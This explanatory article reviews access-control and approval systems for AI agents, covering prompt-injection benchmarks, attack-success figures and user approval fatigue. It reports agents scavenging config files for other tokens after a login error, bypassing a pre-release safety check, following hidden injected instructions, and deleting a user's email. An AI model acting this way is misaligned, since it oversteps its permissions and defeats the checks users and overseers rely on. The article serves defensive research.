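The session also has a budget, which includes ceilings on irreversible actions, total potential damage and computing cost. With a ceiling of two transfers, the system refuses the third. When several agents share a budget, the system has to check the balance and deduct from it in one step, or two agents could both spend the last of it. Zhou and Zhang add that if a purchase request times out, the system should keep the money reserved until it learns whether the purchase went through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*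 (2026) concedes that a compromised agent can still waste its allowance, though it can't duplicate it.

An attacker can get around a session's history by starting another session, and Muruaga's system did not block this attack. A bank could keep the history per account instead, but a longer history also blocks more innocent combinations of events, such as a customer moving house in March and losing a card in April.

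### What an agent should do after a refusal

If the bank refuses an agent's payment to a new payee, the agent should stop trying to make that payment and tell its user what the bank refused and why. It may carry on with the rest of the task, or use another method that its permissions already cover. In Zhou and Zhang's notation, it may choose any adequate plan *π* for which *A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*, where *A*(*π*) is the set of permissions the plan needs and *G* is the set the agent has. If there is no such plan, the user should decide what to do.

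Agents don't always behave this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal log that is much like PocketOS's. An agent hit a login error and searched settings and configuration files for other tokens. Another agent failed a safety check before a software release and retried with an option that skipped the check.

Some of this persistence is deliberate, because an agent that gave up at every error would be of little use. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can respond to a forbidden action by stopping the agent, asking the user or returning an error message. Its default message tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments". This helps the agent finish legitimate work and is reasonably safe if the same rules cover every other tool, but it would be bad advice for an agent that can reach a stray token.

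*AC4A* (2026), another access-control system, offers four responses to a refusal:

- The agent asks the user for the missing permission.
- It suggests a way to avoid the forbidden resource, or asks how to proceed.
- A model works out which permissions are needed, and the user confirms them.
- The agent keeps retrying until the system has set the right permissions automatically.

The first two are the most secure when the user creates the permissions by hand. In the other two, an attacker could manipulate the model that writes the permissions.

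The operator chooses among these responses with an instruction in the agent's system prompt, but the agent may disregard that instruction because of hidden text or an unfinished task. *aiAuthZ* tested 15 models in eight attack scenarios and found refusal rates from 38% to 100%. The most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. An agent can also lose an instruction when it condenses its history, as happened to the assistant that deleted its user's email.

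Enforcement outside the model doesn't depend on the model's output. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes an experiment in which seL4, a small operating-system kernel, confined an agent to a compartment connected only to the functions its task needed. Attacks fooled the model into trying to call other functions 2,095 times, and the kernel blocked every call.

Software can also stop an agent after a set number of refusals. Anthropic's coding tool does this after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, then asks the user to step in. If no user is present, it ends the session.

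An outside check still can't stop an agent that finds a second valid credential for a route the check doesn't cover. The *aiAuthZ* gateway therefore stores credentials itself and adds them only to actions it has approved. A bank can't control credentials this way on a customer's laptop, but it can send the refusal directly to the customer's phone, so the customer can decide what to do even if the agent doesn't report it. The bank can also pause payments from a session after several refusals.

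### What the tests show

Zhou and Zhang's survey covers systems that write rules, identify agents, check actions or control where information goes. Many researchers test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

In Shi and colleagues' system, a language model writes rules for each task before the agent reads anything untrusted. If a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, the first rules allow only a search for that email. As the agent learns more, the model proposes new rules, and a logic program checks whether they would permit anything the old ones did not. If they would, they need approval. Otherwise, they take effect automatically.

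That guarantee had little effect in the main test, where the system automatically approved every widening of the rules to imitate a careless user. The low attack rate came mostly from the quality of the rules. The rate was 2.5% when the first set of rules was kept throughout, and zero when a person reviewed the first rules and each widening.

Muruaga used a harsher test, inserting the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as though the attacker already controlled the model. The test therefore didn't depend on hidden text fooling the model.

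| System and test | Attack success without and with the system | Effect on legitimate work | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change | Every action passes the check, and the user's request is honest |
| Shi and colleagues, Agent Security Bench | 70.3% → 3.9% | Little change | Same |
| Muruaga, AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% → 0% | 8.6 points fewer tasks completed with simulated human approval, 13.9 without | Complete list of forbidden combinations, checked one action at a time |
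| Muruaga, InjecAgent, harm from a single action | 100% → 60.4% | Not measured | Same |
| *aiAuthZ*, eight attack scenarios | Varied by model → 0% | Not measured in this test | Every action goes through the gateway, and users' keys stay secret |

The 60.4% matters most to a bank, because rules about combinations can't stop a single permitted action with the wrong details, such as sending $400 to the wrong account. The bank therefore also needs rules about payees and amounts. The combination rules assume that the list of pairs is complete. When Muruaga removed one pair, the success rate of data-stealing attacks in InjecAgent rose from zero to 39.9%.

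The completion rate also fell more than average on banking tasks. Agents completed 68.8% of them without Muruaga's system, 58.8% with it when a simulated person could approve actions, and 50.0% with it when nobody could approve them. The added delay was negligible. Muruaga's checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an idle laptop, excluding network and model time, and *aiAuthZ* added no more than 0.03 milliseconds per decision.

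Shi and colleagues got their main results with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded only 6.8% of the time without their system and 0.5% with it, so newer models may have less to gain from it. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent can look safe in a test just because it happened not to use its excess permissions. They want benchmarks to measure what an agent could have done as well as what it did.

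### Do people read what they approve?

Many of these designs end by asking the user a question, which helps only if the user reads it. The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

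Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most prompts with its own software, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake. But smaller studies support the result. Of 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script contains.

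One response is to ask for approval less often. Only 6% of the rule changes in Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests needed it. The bank's table likewise requires no approval for checking balances or making small payments to known payees, so a customer might see a few prompts a month where a programmer sees dozens a day. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but fatigue isn't the whole problem, since the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

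Better approval questions may help more. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Users probably rejected some of those plans because they were poor, not dangerous, so the gap is only weak evidence that people judge risk better when they review a whole plan. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it. A bank's prompt can show both: "Pay $400 to Lee Plumbing, a new payee? You can cancel until 6 pm tomorrow." It can also include facts beyond the payment itself, such as a change of address the day before, which might be the only sign that something is wrong.

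Software can also do some of the reviewing. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* identified screening that adapts to risk as the only approach said to offer both high security and few interruptions, but found no product that used it. Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default on several plans in August, comes close. A classifier reviews the riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user didn't authorise. It stopped 89% of the commands that the testers had seen.

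The classifier did slightly worse on real mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 cases where an agent had overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

A bank would find such screening harder, because Anthropic's classifier reads what the user told the agent and the bank can't. But an approval prompt from a bank is more noticeable when the customer hasn't tried to pay anyone than a coding tool's fiftieth prompt of the working day, though I know of no study that measures how many customers would refuse. A daily limit protects even customers who approve the payment, as long as they can't raise the limit just by approving another prompt.
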